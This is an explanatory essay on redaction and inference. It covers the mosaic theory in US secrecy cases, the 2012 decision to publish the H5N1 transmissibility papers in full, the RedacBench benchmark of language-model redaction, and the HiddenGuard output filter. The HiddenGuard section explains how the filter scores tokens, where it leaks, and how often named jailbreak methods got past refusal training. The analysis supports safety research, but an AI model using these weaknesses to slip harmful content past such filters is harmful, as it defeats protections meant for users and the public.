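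Pozen explained the point about falsifiability in a radio interview that year, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. When the government argues that some unnamed adversary might use a fact in some unknown way, the other side has almost nothing to rebut, so the argument will appeal to an agency whose case for secrecy is weak. He added that people combine pieces of information whenever they learn anything, so every case is in a sense a mosaic case, and the metaphor gives judges no reason to treat some cases differently.

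Pozen's most egregious example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After the 2001 attacks, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public, arguing that scattered details from them might help terrorists. The court accepted the closure of all the hearings without looking at what any one of them might reveal, and remarked that it was unable to see the mosaic. Pozen found this a strange reason to defer, because he didn't see why a court shown the pieces should be less able than anyone else to see the mosaic.

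The government answers that judges cannot see all the relevant facts. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court wrote that the director of the CIA must be familiar with "the whole picture", as judges are not, and that his decisions deserved great deference. It added that explaining why a fact must stay secret could itself tell a foreign agency something useful. The sensitive filings in the *Progressive* case suggest that this concern is reasonable, but they also show that the government can explain itself to a judge in confidence. It should therefore still have to give its reasons, even when giving them in public would be dangerous.

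The reply is strongest on the fourth premise. An intelligence officer can probably assess better than a judge what a foreign service could infer from a detail. But expertise doesn't remove the incentive to overclaim, and when nobody can check the experts, both their mistakes and their exaggerations will go unnoticed. Pozen argued that courts should defer without abdicating, which is close to what Craven proposed in 1972.

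By 2005 only one person had defeated a mosaic argument in a freedom of information case, according to the interview. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice* a reporter asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that it need not immediately disclose to the people searched. The government said that adversaries could study the figures and adapt. The court considered how that would work, found the argument too weak, and ordered the release. Pozen acknowledged that the government wins most national security cases of any kind, so its record with mosaic arguments doesn't prove that judges are especially credulous about them.

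*Gerstein* differs from *Sims* in how well the agency's explanation could withstand scrutiny. The CIA could say that a university's name would lead to a handful of scientists, but it is difficult to say which warrant a national total would reveal. A court can ask for that much detail without claiming to know more about espionage than the CIA does.

### Recent rulings and guidance

Courts still ask agencies for an explanation, though often not a very thorough one. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), a man had requested the FBI's records about its possible use of the mosaic theory. The D.C. Circuit overturned a ruling in the FBI's favour because the bureau had not adequately explained how it had handled the files.

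The same court, the D.C. Circuit, was more easily satisfied in *Accuracy in Media v. United States Department of Defense* (July 2026), a case about records of the 2012 attack on American facilities in Benghazi, Libya. The judges applied Executive Order 13526 and accepted the agencies' sworn explanations as "logical" and "plausible". They declined to look further because the appellant offered only speculation that the agencies were acting in bad faith.

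The FBI's part in the case shows how much an agency can withhold once it worries about inference. It first refused to confirm or deny that it had any records, on the principle that even their existence can be informative. After a magistrate judge found that response unsatisfactory, the FBI acknowledged the records but withheld them in full, partly because of the risk that suspects could use them to estimate the scope of the investigation. The appeals court also accepted that the bureau could not separate out any harmless parts for release. Withholding a whole file removes the clues that a redacted page would leave, but the public learns nothing from the file.

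Official guidance now treats aggregation as a routine risk in handling data. The U.S. Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) explains how to assess and reduce the risk whenever staff aggregate data, including by joining two or more data products. The Department of Defense's training document *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* warns that unclassified information may become more sensitive or even classified when aggregated. Both apply the logic of the compilation rule to people inside the government, who can control what they combine.

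According to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports* (2026), the Pentagon took down the unclassified annual reports of its independent weapons testing office on 30 July 2026, out of concern that AI could turn them into classified intelligence. Critics objected that Congress and outside researchers would lose a means of oversight. AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts, but the reports had been public for years. Any foreign intelligence service that wanted them has probably kept copies, so removing them now mainly affects readers who didn't save them.

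## The 2011 proposal to publish bird flu papers without their methods

In the *Progressive* case, the American government tried to block an article entirely. In 2011 it took a milder approach to two scientific papers about bird flu, asking the authors and journals to publish the conclusions without the methods. Its advisers changed their minds within months, and both papers appeared in full.

The papers concerned H5N1, a flu virus that rarely infected people but had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.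 The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams' work.

### The December recommendation

The manuscripts reached the White House's national security staff, who were worried enough to involve the health department. The department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what to do. The board could only give advice, because it had no legal authority over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

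NIH published the board's recommendations on 20 December 2011 in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the work's public health benefits and the safety measures they had taken.

Board members explained their unanimous recommendation in *Science* on 31 January 2012, in an article reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013). They judged that publishing everything could cause harm "of unusually high magnitude" that outweighed the benefit, and that publishing the basic result would still warn the world to prepare. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. It also departed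 from the board's position in 2005, when it supported open publication of work reconstructing the 1918 flu virus.

According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the journals' editors would consider leaving out data only if the flu researchers and health officials who needed the full details had some way to get them. The government began looking for a way to provide that access.

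### The reversal in March

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given the urgent public health need for the information.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. One author had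 clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught the virus that way. The majority also thought the data might help officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding information they needed.

The majority still believed that some details should stay out of print. It warned against adding any information to Fouchier's paper that would show how to make a virus with both properties.

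Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a more practical explanation. He told *One Study, Two Paths* that they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency was willing to run one. The two explanations are compatible, but Berns's makes the vote weak evidence on whether deleting the methods would have kept them from an adversary. Although members could choose redaction in December, by March anyone who still preferred it had in practice to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

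*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's later that year, after the Dutch government had required an export licence for it under European rules meant to prevent the spread of weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), who had both served on the board, confirm in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that both papers appeared with full information after some changes to the text.

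### The six dissenters

The dissenting members voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, whose viruses they considered less dangerous, and agreed with the majority about the value of international cooperation, so they did not object to openness in general. They disagreed with the majority mainly about how dangerous Fouchier's altered viruses were. The majority thought the viruses were less dangerous than the board had feared, while to the minority they appeared as dangerous as the original strain.

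One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH about how it had run the meeting. His letter leaked, and *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarised it in CIDRAP News, which is published by the research centre he directed. He wrote that the agenda and speakers had presented a "one-sided" picture. The experts who told the board how hard the work would be to repeat did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He also thought the classified security briefing was almost useless, because it ignored rogue scientists and careless laboratories.

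NIH's Amy Patterson replied that the agenda was meant only to produce a rigorous discussion. In CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, she added that her staff had sent members a draft and found no comments from Osterholm. This reasonably answers the charge that officials had planned the outcome. But she also said that NIH had invited extra flu experts to inform the board, which does little to answer the objection about relying on flu experts.

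Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted no, later concluded that the arrangement itself was at fault. She proposed an independent presidential commission that would limit the role of the agency that funded the research, because that agency has a stake in seeing it published (Ehrlich 2014, in *H5N1*).

### Which readers a deletion stops

The WHO participants doubted that redaction would work even if the details stayed secret. The methods were not new, and some participants thought that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing. They may have overestimated how easy this would be, because they had the full papers, and missing details seem easier to work out to someone who has already seen them. A fairer test would have been to give specialists only the redacted version and ask them to supply the missing details.

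Still, a specialist might not need the missing methods. The two teams had reached similar results in different ways, so a third team might find another, and it would know from the published conclusion that the goal was achievable. The board wanted to publish that conclusion to warn health officials, but doing so would also inform skilled adversaries.

A novice, by contrast, may be unable to use even the complete paper. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, argue that the board overlooked this. A paper's methods section is usually a brief overview rather than a set of instructions, and much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice and hard to put into words. They describe two researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute who worked side by side on an unrelated experiment with the same materials. One got 2,000 successes and the other got 20. A stranger with only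 the published paper is likely to do worse than either.

A recipe shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose an editor deletes the quantities and baking times from a recipe for croissants:

| Reader | With the full recipe | With the redacted recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Has never baked | Fails | Fails |
| Keen amateur | Succeeds | Fails |
| Professional baker | Succeeds | Succeeds after a few trials |

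The deletion changes the outcome only for the amateur. More generally, deletion stops only readers who have enough skill to use the full text but not enough to use the redacted one. Less skilled readers would have failed even with the full text, and more skilled readers succeed without the deleted parts, though perhaps more slowly. The residual harm therefore depends on who is likely to read the text and what they can already do. The same applies when software deletes harmful words from a model's answer.

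Nobody had a good estimate of either threshold for the bird flu papers. Ehrlich says the board discussed who could repeat the work and how readily. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye object that it never interviewed the people who did the laboratory work, and Osterholm wanted an unbiased review of whether newer technology would let people without much expertise repeat it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye expected the opposite answer from Osterholm, but all three agreed that the board had not heard from the right people.

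The thresholds also fall as techniques become easier. Imperiale and Relman (2017), in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, note that school laboratories now use techniques that only highly sophisticated laboratories could master in the 1990s. A deletion that stops a moderately skilled reader today may not stop that reader in ten years. By then, though, someone who can't use even the full paper today may need only the deleted details.

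By November 2012 the board had made skill part of its guidance. One of its four signs that a flu study might need restricted publication was that misusing it would require little or no further information and only readily accessible expertise, technology and materials. The board acknowledged that people might disagree about when that was true.

### What was already known

Critics also objected that redaction came too late. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier reported his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board had reviewed the papers. The journals' reviewers had also read the papers, and 22 more people read them in Geneva.

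The talk made the main result public, but the board was willing to publish that result. Deleting the methods would have been pointless only if they had got out too. Neither the WHO's report nor the board's March findings lists an earlier leak as a reason for dropping redaction. Letting a few dozen people read a manuscript in confidence also spreads its contents far less than letting anyone download it.

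Later research was probably a bigger problem than earlier talks. Osterholm wrote that Fouchier had told the March meeting about a further result not in his manuscript. Osterholm also asked how the board would treat the next paper if it differed only slightly from this one. Here too, small additions could be harmful together even if each was acceptable by itself.

### Sharing the removed details

Redaction would have harmed public health much less if the people who needed the full papers could still have received them. The WHO participants asked who would decide on access, by what criteria, and how to keep the details confidential once laboratories around the world had them. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, though they thought future cases might need one.

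Confidentiality gets harder as the list of recipients grows. Suppose 100 laboratories receive the details, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking them. The chance that none leaks is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A shorter list would be safer, but it would probably leave out some laboratories that have to deal with outbreaks.

A 1985 US presidential directive was also a legal obstacle. Under it, federally funded basic research is either open or classified, unless other laws restrict it. Imperiale and Casadevall explain that classification was impractical because the researchers had done the work in an open setting. However, the directive limits only what the government may impose, so a journal can still agree with its authors to leave something out.

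Officials told the board in March that they were still looking for a secure system, and the board reported in November that none existed. Imperiale and Relman later proposed that a group of scientists, security experts and members of the public decide what to restrict and who may see it. They suggested that scientific societies might hold the information, since researchers abroad may not trust a government to do so. They conceded that hackers might get in, but argued that slowing access to dangerous information is better than making it freely available at once. This is a sensible standard for redaction as long as someone uses the delay to prepare.

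### What public health would have lost

The majority expected the full data to help monitor viruses in animals and people, assess the risk from new strains, and plan vaccine stocks. The minority doubted that much of this would happen soon. Viruses in nature might not evolve as they had in the laboratory, so focusing on the published changes could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

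Osterholm added that the board had heard from nobody who did frontline surveillance, and that experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him the data would change little without major new resources. The majority said only that the data "may" help. Its case for a practical benefit was therefore weak, although its worry about international cooperation did not depend on the data being immediately useful.

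A case from 2013 is better evidence of the drawbacks of redaction. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a report of a new botulinum toxin that existing treatments apparently could not neutralise, but withheld its genetic sequence until an antidote was available. Imperiale and Casadevall recount that other researchers could therefore neither check the finding nor begin work on countermeasures. Later work showed that existing treatments did neutralise the toxin. The journal acted responsibly given what it knew, but withholding the sequence delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed.

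### Current American policy

Official wording has moved somewhat towards allowing restrictions. Epstein notes that scientists were expected to share results "broadly" under a 2013 framework for funding H5N1 research, and to communicate them "responsibly" under 2017 guidance on a wider class of pathogens.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaces the policies of 2012 to 2024. It bars federal funding for research that would make biological agents more dangerous in specified ways, so it mostly applies before there is a paper to redact. It says journals "should consider" special review of manuscripts describing research that might fall into this category. Authors must describe their precautions in the cover letter if a journal asks. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security.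 The policy sets no rule for deleting methods from a paper and creates no system for sharing what an editor removes. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, also from 2026, still recommends developing both the rule and the system.

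## RedacBench: how much information survives when words are masked

The advisers on the bird flu papers had to guess what a reader could work out from a version without the methods. RedacBench, which Jeon and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, examines the same question for redacted emails and student essays. One language model redacts a text, and a judge model then assesses which facts a reader could still infer.

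### Propositions and the two scores

The benchmark has 514 human-written texts and 187 security policies, which are rules about what must stay confidential. Each text comes with a list of the propositions a reader could infer from it, about 16 per text and 8,053 in all. A proposition is sensitive if it violates one of the policies, and harmless otherwise.

The redacting model receives a text and the policies that apply to it. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1-mini, then reads the redacted text and checks each proposition against it. This gives two scores:

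- Security = sensitive propositions removed ÷ all sensitive propositions
- Utility = harmless propositions kept ÷ all harmless propositions

Suppose an office has a policy against revealing anything about employees' health, and somebody writes this notice:

"Priya is away next week for a knee operation at St Anne's Hospital and will need the lift when she gets back. Tom will cover the front desk from eight. The key is in the top drawer, parcels go to the second floor, and the printer is working again."

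The four sensitive propositions are that Priya is having hospital treatment, that the treatment is an operation, that the problem is her knee, and that she will find stairs difficult afterwards. The notice never states the last one, but a reader can infer it from its mention of the lift. The six harmless propositions are that Priya is away next week, that Tom will cover the desk, that he starts at eight, and the facts about the key, the parcels and the printer.

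Masking only the words "knee operation" hides two of the four sensitive facts. The notice still mentions the hospital and the lift, so a reader can probably infer the other two. Security is therefore 50 percent, while utility is 100 percent because all six harmless facts survive. A more cautious editor might rewrite the notice: "A colleague is away, and Tom will cover the front desk. Parcels go to the second floor, and the printer is working again." This raises security to 100 percent but keeps only three of the six harmless facts, so utility falls to 50 percent.

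### Masking compared with rewriting

Jeon and colleagues tested eleven models from 2025 with two main methods. One was masking, in which they told the model to cover whatever violated the policies and preserve as much of the rest as possible. Masking deleted the covered words, unlike the boxes in some court files, which left the text underneath. Even so, it removed only about 36 to 52 percent of the sensitive propositions, depending on the model, while keeping about 73 to 85 percent of the harmless ones.

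In the other method, adversarial redaction, the model first lists everything in the text that violates the policies and explains why. It then rewrites those passages in more general terms, so that "John Doe" becomes "the employee". One round removed 47 to 72 percent of the sensitive propositions. A second round, applied to the output of the first, raised this to between 57 and 81 percent. Two rounds with GPT-5-mini gave the highest security score, 80.9 percent, but kept only 37.6 percent of the harmless propositions.

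The table gives security and then utility, in percent, for four of the models.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 36.4 / 82.0 | 44.6 / 78.3 | 37.1 / 79.3 | 51.6 / 72.8 |
| One rewrite | 68.2 / 55.1 | 59.5 / 68.6 | 46.5 / 75.2 | 63.5 / 59.1 |
| Two rewrites | 77.0 / 44.4 | 68.5 / 55.8 | 57.4 / 64.2 | 75.8 / 44.4 |

One text, in which a manager at the energy company Enron recommends an employee for an award, shows what masking tends to leave behind. GPT-4.1-mini masked the names but left in that the employee had filled a gap during a colleague's personal leave and had worked seven days a week for about two months. Anyone who was in the office at the time could probably identify her. The first rewrite said only that the employee had covered extra responsibilities during an absence, but it left in the first names of the sender and the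 recipient, which masking had hidden. A second rewrite replaced them.

This helps to explain why better models gain little from masking. A better model may find the sensitive words more reliably, but the rest of the sentence remains and often still conveys the fact. Rewriting lets the model change the whole sentence, and listing the violations first can help a model that reasons well notice what a reader could infer. Within the GPT-5 family, security after one rewrite was 51.9 percent for the smallest model, 63.4 for the middle one and 72.3 for the largest. With masking, all three scored between 38 and 42 percent.

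This explanation is tentative for two reasons. The instructions did not forbid masking a whole sentence, so the ceiling partly reflects how the models understood the request. Also, only the rewriting method had the model list the violations first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting. A fairer comparison would have asked for the same list before masking.

Larger models also did not always score higher on security. Qwen3-4B scored higher than the larger Qwen3-8B with every method, and after a single rewrite the smallest GPT-4.1 model scored 64.1 percent, compared with 53.7 percent for the middle one. In both cases the smaller model also kept fewer harmless facts, so it may simply have deleted more.

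### How selective the models were

A redactor that deleted 40 percent of propositions at random would score about 40 on security and 60 on utility. The two scores of any random redactor would add up to about 100, however much it deleted. GPT-4.1's scores add up to 118 for masking, 123 after one rewrite and 121 after two. Rewriting removed far more sensitive information than masking did, but by this measure it was only slightly better at separating sensitive from harmless information.

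Jeon and colleagues did much better when they redacted the texts by hand. One version scored 62.8 percent on security and 85.2 on utility, a total of 148, making it much more secure than GPT-4.1's masking and slightly more useful. The researchers had built the benchmark and knew what it would count, which probably helped. Still, their result suggests that the models lose so much harmless information because they redact clumsily, not because the task requires it.

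Repeating the process can sometimes make up for a weaker model. GPT-4.1-mini after seven rounds slightly surpassed GPT-5 after two, but the smallest GPT-4.1 model gained almost nothing from repetition. Rewriting can also introduce errors, which the utility score doesn't penalise. In a separate check on GPT-4.1's rewrites, 3.36 percent of the propositions had no support in the original text.

In another experiment, the smallest GPT-4.1 model received each text a piece at a time and had to redact each piece before seeing the next. Security fell from 64.1 to 55.2 percent, while utility rose from 52.6 to 60.9 percent. The researchers attribute the fall in security to passages that may become sensitive only because of later text. That is plausible, and a filter that checks each response separately has the same difficulty with a series of questions. But the sum of the two scores hardly changed,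 so the model may just have deleted less of everything.

### How much depends on the judge

Compared with human annotations, GPT-4.1-mini missed 1.45 percent of the facts that a reader could infer and wrongly counted 2.62 percent of the other facts as inferable. The second kind of error makes security look slightly worse than it is. Both rates are low, but the scores changed greatly when other judges scored GPT-4.1's redactions. The table shows each judge's security score for the same texts.

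| Judge | Masking | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 31.8% | 43.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.4% | 68.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9% | 83.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.2% | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 92.6% | 96.6% |

By GPT-5's count, masking removed most of the sensitive facts, but also most of the harmless ones. GPT-5 scored the utility of the masked texts at 36.8 percent, while GPT-4.1-mini scored it at 82.0 percent. The researchers found that more capable judges required stronger evidence before accepting that a reader could infer something. In Priya's notice, a lenient judge would infer from "a [blank] at St Anne's Hospital" that she is having treatment, but a strict one might not, since she could be going there for a training course.

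For confidential information, the lenient standard seems closer to the real risk, since an adversary can often act on a good guess. But the choice of standard decides whether masking looks like a failure or a fair success, so the figure of 36 to 52 percent shouldn't be quoted as a property of masking alone. Two findings are more reliable because they held under every judge. Masking scored lower on security than one rewrite, and one rewrite scored lower than two. GPT-4.1's security and utility scores also added up to between 115 and 126, so it was never very selective about what it removed.

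*Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) provides a partial outside check. It used RedacBench's method of checking propositions to see whether edited texts had kept the content they were supposed to keep, and GPT-4.1-mini agreed well with human readers (a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That supports the model's judgments about utility, but it doesn't settle how readily a reader could infer a fact that an editor had tried to remove, which is where the standard matters most for security.

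### The choice of texts

Two-thirds of the texts (342) are Enron emails. Another 136 are Hillary Clinton emails released by the State Department, and 36 are student essays. All are in English. Because all were already public, a judge may have seen the originals in training and could recall a deleted fact instead of inferring it, which would make redaction look less secure than it is. Recall probably doesn't explain the gap between the judges, because the largest models would be expected to remember the most, and they found the fewest surviving facts.

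The labels are also debatable, because people disagree about what is sensitive. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) stress in *RedactionBench* that sensitivity depends on who holds the information, why, and in what context. RedacBench reduces the problem by giving the model written policies, but somebody still had to decide which propositions violated them.

### Inference and danger

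RedacBench's texts contain confidential information, not instructions for causing harm, so its results can show that readers can still infer content after masking, but not that this content is dangerous. The results give a reason to suspect that the meaning of answers masked by HiddenGuard might survive, but they don't measure how much it would help someone cause harm.

Part of the reason is that the security score counts every sensitive proposition equally, although some would help an adversary far more than others. When Jeon and colleagues weighted the policies by severity from 1 to 5, no model's security score fell by more than about one point. But they had rated 85 percent of the policies 4 or 5, so the weights could hardly have changed the scores much.

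In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a consequence by testing whether an attacker can identify the person a text describes. They applied 12 anonymisation tools to invented texts based on US census data, then had a language model try to recover the personal details. A person counted as identified if the model recovered something like an address, or a combination of details that fewer than five people were likely to share, so a birth date matters much more than a gender. The risk of identification was 44 percent when the details appeared in their usual form and 69 percent when they were written in unusual ways. Most of the tools did little about details that the text only implied.

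*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2026) found a similar gap in court judgments and invented online posts. Even when a tool masked more than 90 percent of the text spans containing personal data, it could protect as few as 33 percent of personal details from inference. Tools focused on protecting one person also left others in the same document more exposed. So the weakness of masking doesn't depend on RedacBench's texts or its judge, although both of these studies also concern privacy.

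### Models that edit their own answers

A model can also redact what it has just written. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models. Each model drafted an answer under a safety prompt, then an evaluator marked the sensitive passages and an editor rewrote them, for up to three rounds. The safety prompt alone cut the average share of answers with sensitive content from 78 to 55 percent, and the editing cut it by only 4 more points, to 51 percent. With both steps, average quality fell from 6.04 to 5.45 out of 10.

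Suleymanov and colleagues report that GPT-5 made its answers safer by adding nuance, while smaller models cut text. Their figures suggest that the prompt caused most of these changes too. GPT-5's average answer grew from 1,202 characters to 1,446 before any editing, and the editor then shortened it to 1,393. Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 1,479 to 436 before editing and to 394 afterwards. Their "hazardous" information category covers false claims that could endanger the public, such as that disinfectant cures COVID-19. Like RedacBench, their test doesn't cover accurate instructions for doing harm.

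Sometimes an editing model reveals what it removed by mentioning the removal. Zhang and colleagues asked six newer models, including GPT-5.6, to draft a document for somebody else, and had the user withdraw one item along the way. About half the replies mentioned the change, sometimes naming the item, as in a note to a friend that began by promising to leave out a relative's medical appointment. A reader who saw only the reply could recover the withdrawn item about 13 percent of the time, nearly always because of the remark about the edit. In a test on 1,239 replies, deleting the sentence with that remark cut the number of recovered items from 303 to 24, while deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length left 293.

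## HiddenGuard: deleting harmful words from a model's answer

HiddenGuard redacts dangerous words from an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas the models in RedacBench redacted confidential words from texts that people had already finished. Mei and colleagues released a preprint in 2024 and published the system in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. The published abstract repeats the preprint's main result, an accuracy score above 90 percent for finding and redacting harmful content, and adds that the system works "without loss in capability". The preprint's detailed measurements support both claims only with qualifications.

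### Two scores for every word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and uses them to choose the next token. HiddenGuard reads these numbers near the end of the process and leaves the model itself unchanged. It has two trained parts. The activator judges whether the text as a whole has become harmful, and the router, a small separate network, judges individual tokens. In the algorithm that Mei and colleagues give in the preprint, each new token goes through these steps:

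1. The activator gives the text so far a score, s, between 0 and 1.
2. The model chooses its next token.
3. If s is above a threshold τ, the system is in "redaction mode", and the router gives the new token a score of its own, r, also between 0 and 1.
4. If r is above another threshold, ξ, the user sees [REDACTED] in place of the token. Otherwise the user sees the token.
5. Either way, the model adds the original token to its own copy of the text and continues from there.

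The rule for token number j is therefore:

redact if s > τ and r_j > ξ; otherwise show the token.

Requiring both scores protects harmless uses of alarming words. Mei and colleagues imagine a user who wants help with a "killer slideshow". The router might give "killer" a high score, but the activator should give the conversation a low one, so the word stays. In a harmful answer, the activator's score is high throughout, so the router has to pick out the dangerous words and leave the rest.

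The preprint is less clear about how much context the router has. Its formula lets the router read several tokens on either side of the token it is scoring, but its algorithm shows or hides each token immediately, before the model has written the next ones. In live use, the router would have to score each token without seeing later ones, or the system would have to briefly delay the text. This could matter for a phrase that becomes dangerous only at its last word.

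### How much harmful text it found

Mei and colleagues collected 4,993 harmful texts written by models without safeguards. GPT-4o marked the harmful passages, and the researchers refined its marks and converted them into a label for each token. They kept 999 of the texts for testing.

They report precision, the share of redacted material that was labelled harmful, and recall, the share of harmful material that the system redacted. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into a kind of average:

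F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The preprint scores the router by two standards. The strict one requires it to redact every token of a harmful passage, and the lenient one requires at least 90 percent of the tokens. The table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order.

| Model | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 / 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.93 / 0.90 |
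| Mistral 7B | 0.93 / 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.97 / 0.96 |

The strict result for Mistral contains a mistake. F1 always lies between precision and recall, but the printed F1 of 0.8488 is lower than both the precision (0.9296) and the recall (0.8687). Those two values would give an F1 of about 0.898. Or the precision may be the misprint, since a value near 0.83 would fit the printed F1. The preprint cites Mistral's rise from 0.8488 to 0.9629 as evidence that the router does much better with some flexibility. If the strict F1 was 0.898, the rise was about 6 points instead of 11.

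Even with that correction, no model reaches 0.90 by the strict standard, so the claim of "over 90%" depends on the lenient one. Mei and colleagues chose the lenient standard because volunteers consistently agreed that removing 90 percent of a harmful passage sufficiently neutralised it. That may well be true of a threat or an insult, but in a set of instructions, two visible tokens out of twenty could include the one number a reader needs.

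Recall has the same weakness. A recall of 0.87 means that the router misses 13 of every 100 harmful tokens, and the score would be the same whether those 13 were conjunctions or quantities. (Because the preprint defines its standards by passages, the figure may instead mean that 13 of every 100 harmful passages kept at least one visible token, but that doesn't show whether the token mattered either.) If an answer contains three crucial quantities and the router has an independent 13 percent chance of missing each, the chance that at least one stays visible is 1 − 0.87³, or about 34 percent. In practice the misses probably aren't independent, since a router that misclassifies one step of a procedure is likely to misclassify the words around it too.

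The labels are also uncertain. Li, Sheng and colleagues, who built a different safeguard in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), asked a capable model to pick out the harmful words in an answer, but checked the results by hand and rejected them as unreasonable. They instead had a model judge whole sentences, and labelled every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. HiddenGuard's labels also began with a model's choices, although Mei and colleagues refined them. A high score therefore shows that the router's choices match the labels, but not necessarily that it finds the words an adversary would want.

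The activator scores higher, with an accuracy of at least 99.97 percent on all three models, but Mei and colleagues count it as successful if it responds within the first 10 percent of the harmful tokens. The system redacts nothing until the activator responds. In an answer with 200 harmful tokens, the user could therefore see 20 of them before redaction began, and the activator would still count as successful.

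When the researchers removed the router, which judges individual words, F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.77, and when they removed the activator, which judges context, it fell to 0.65. Judging context apparently mattered more than judging individual words, which fits their objection that a word-by-word filter misses how words combine.

### Attacks and ordinary tasks

Mei and colleagues also tested HiddenGuard against jailbreaks, using 200 harmful requests on which earlier attacks had succeeded most often. They compared it with the same models relying only on refusal training. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first against the refusal-trained model and then against HiddenGuard.

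| Model | Plain request | GCG | PEZ | TAP-Transfer | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 33.8 → 1.8 | 37.3 → 2.0 | 12.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4 → 1.1 | 40.0 → 0.9 | 36.2 → 2.0 | 11.6 → 1.4 | 38.5 → 6.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 → 15.2 | 71.6 → 4.9 | 82.7 → 6.4 | 73.8 → 2.1 | 66.3 → 5.8 |

GCG and PEZ add a computed string of tokens to the request, while the last two methods have a language model write the attack. HiddenGuard did better in all 15 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Oddly, on Mistral, plain requests got past HiddenGuard more than twice as often as any of the disguised ones, and the preprint does not explain why.

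HiddenGuard had an advantage against these attacks because they aim to stop a model from refusing, and HiddenGuard doesn't depend on refusal. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that its performance against new kinds of jailbreak is unknown. The success rates also depend on an evaluator judging the answer as it stands, so an answer with several words missing may no longer count as a success for the attacker, even if a reader could fill in the gaps.

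To check that redaction didn't spoil ordinary answers, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10. All six scores fell slightly, so "without loss in capability" overstates the preprint's results. The largest drop on MMLU-Pro was from 41.0 to 39.6, for Llama 3, and no MT-Bench score fell by more than 0.2. The most likely cause is the redaction of harmless words, because the system leaves the underlying model unchanged and lets it continue from its original tokens.

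### A recipe with one number missing

Continuing from the original token keeps the answer fluent, but it also means that later text can depend on the word the user is not supposed to see. Suppose a bakery treats the amount of sugar in its cake as a trade secret, and its chatbot answers a customer like this:

"Add [REDACTED] grams of sugar to the butter, one 50-gram scoop at a time. After the fourth scoop, beat the mixture until it is pale."

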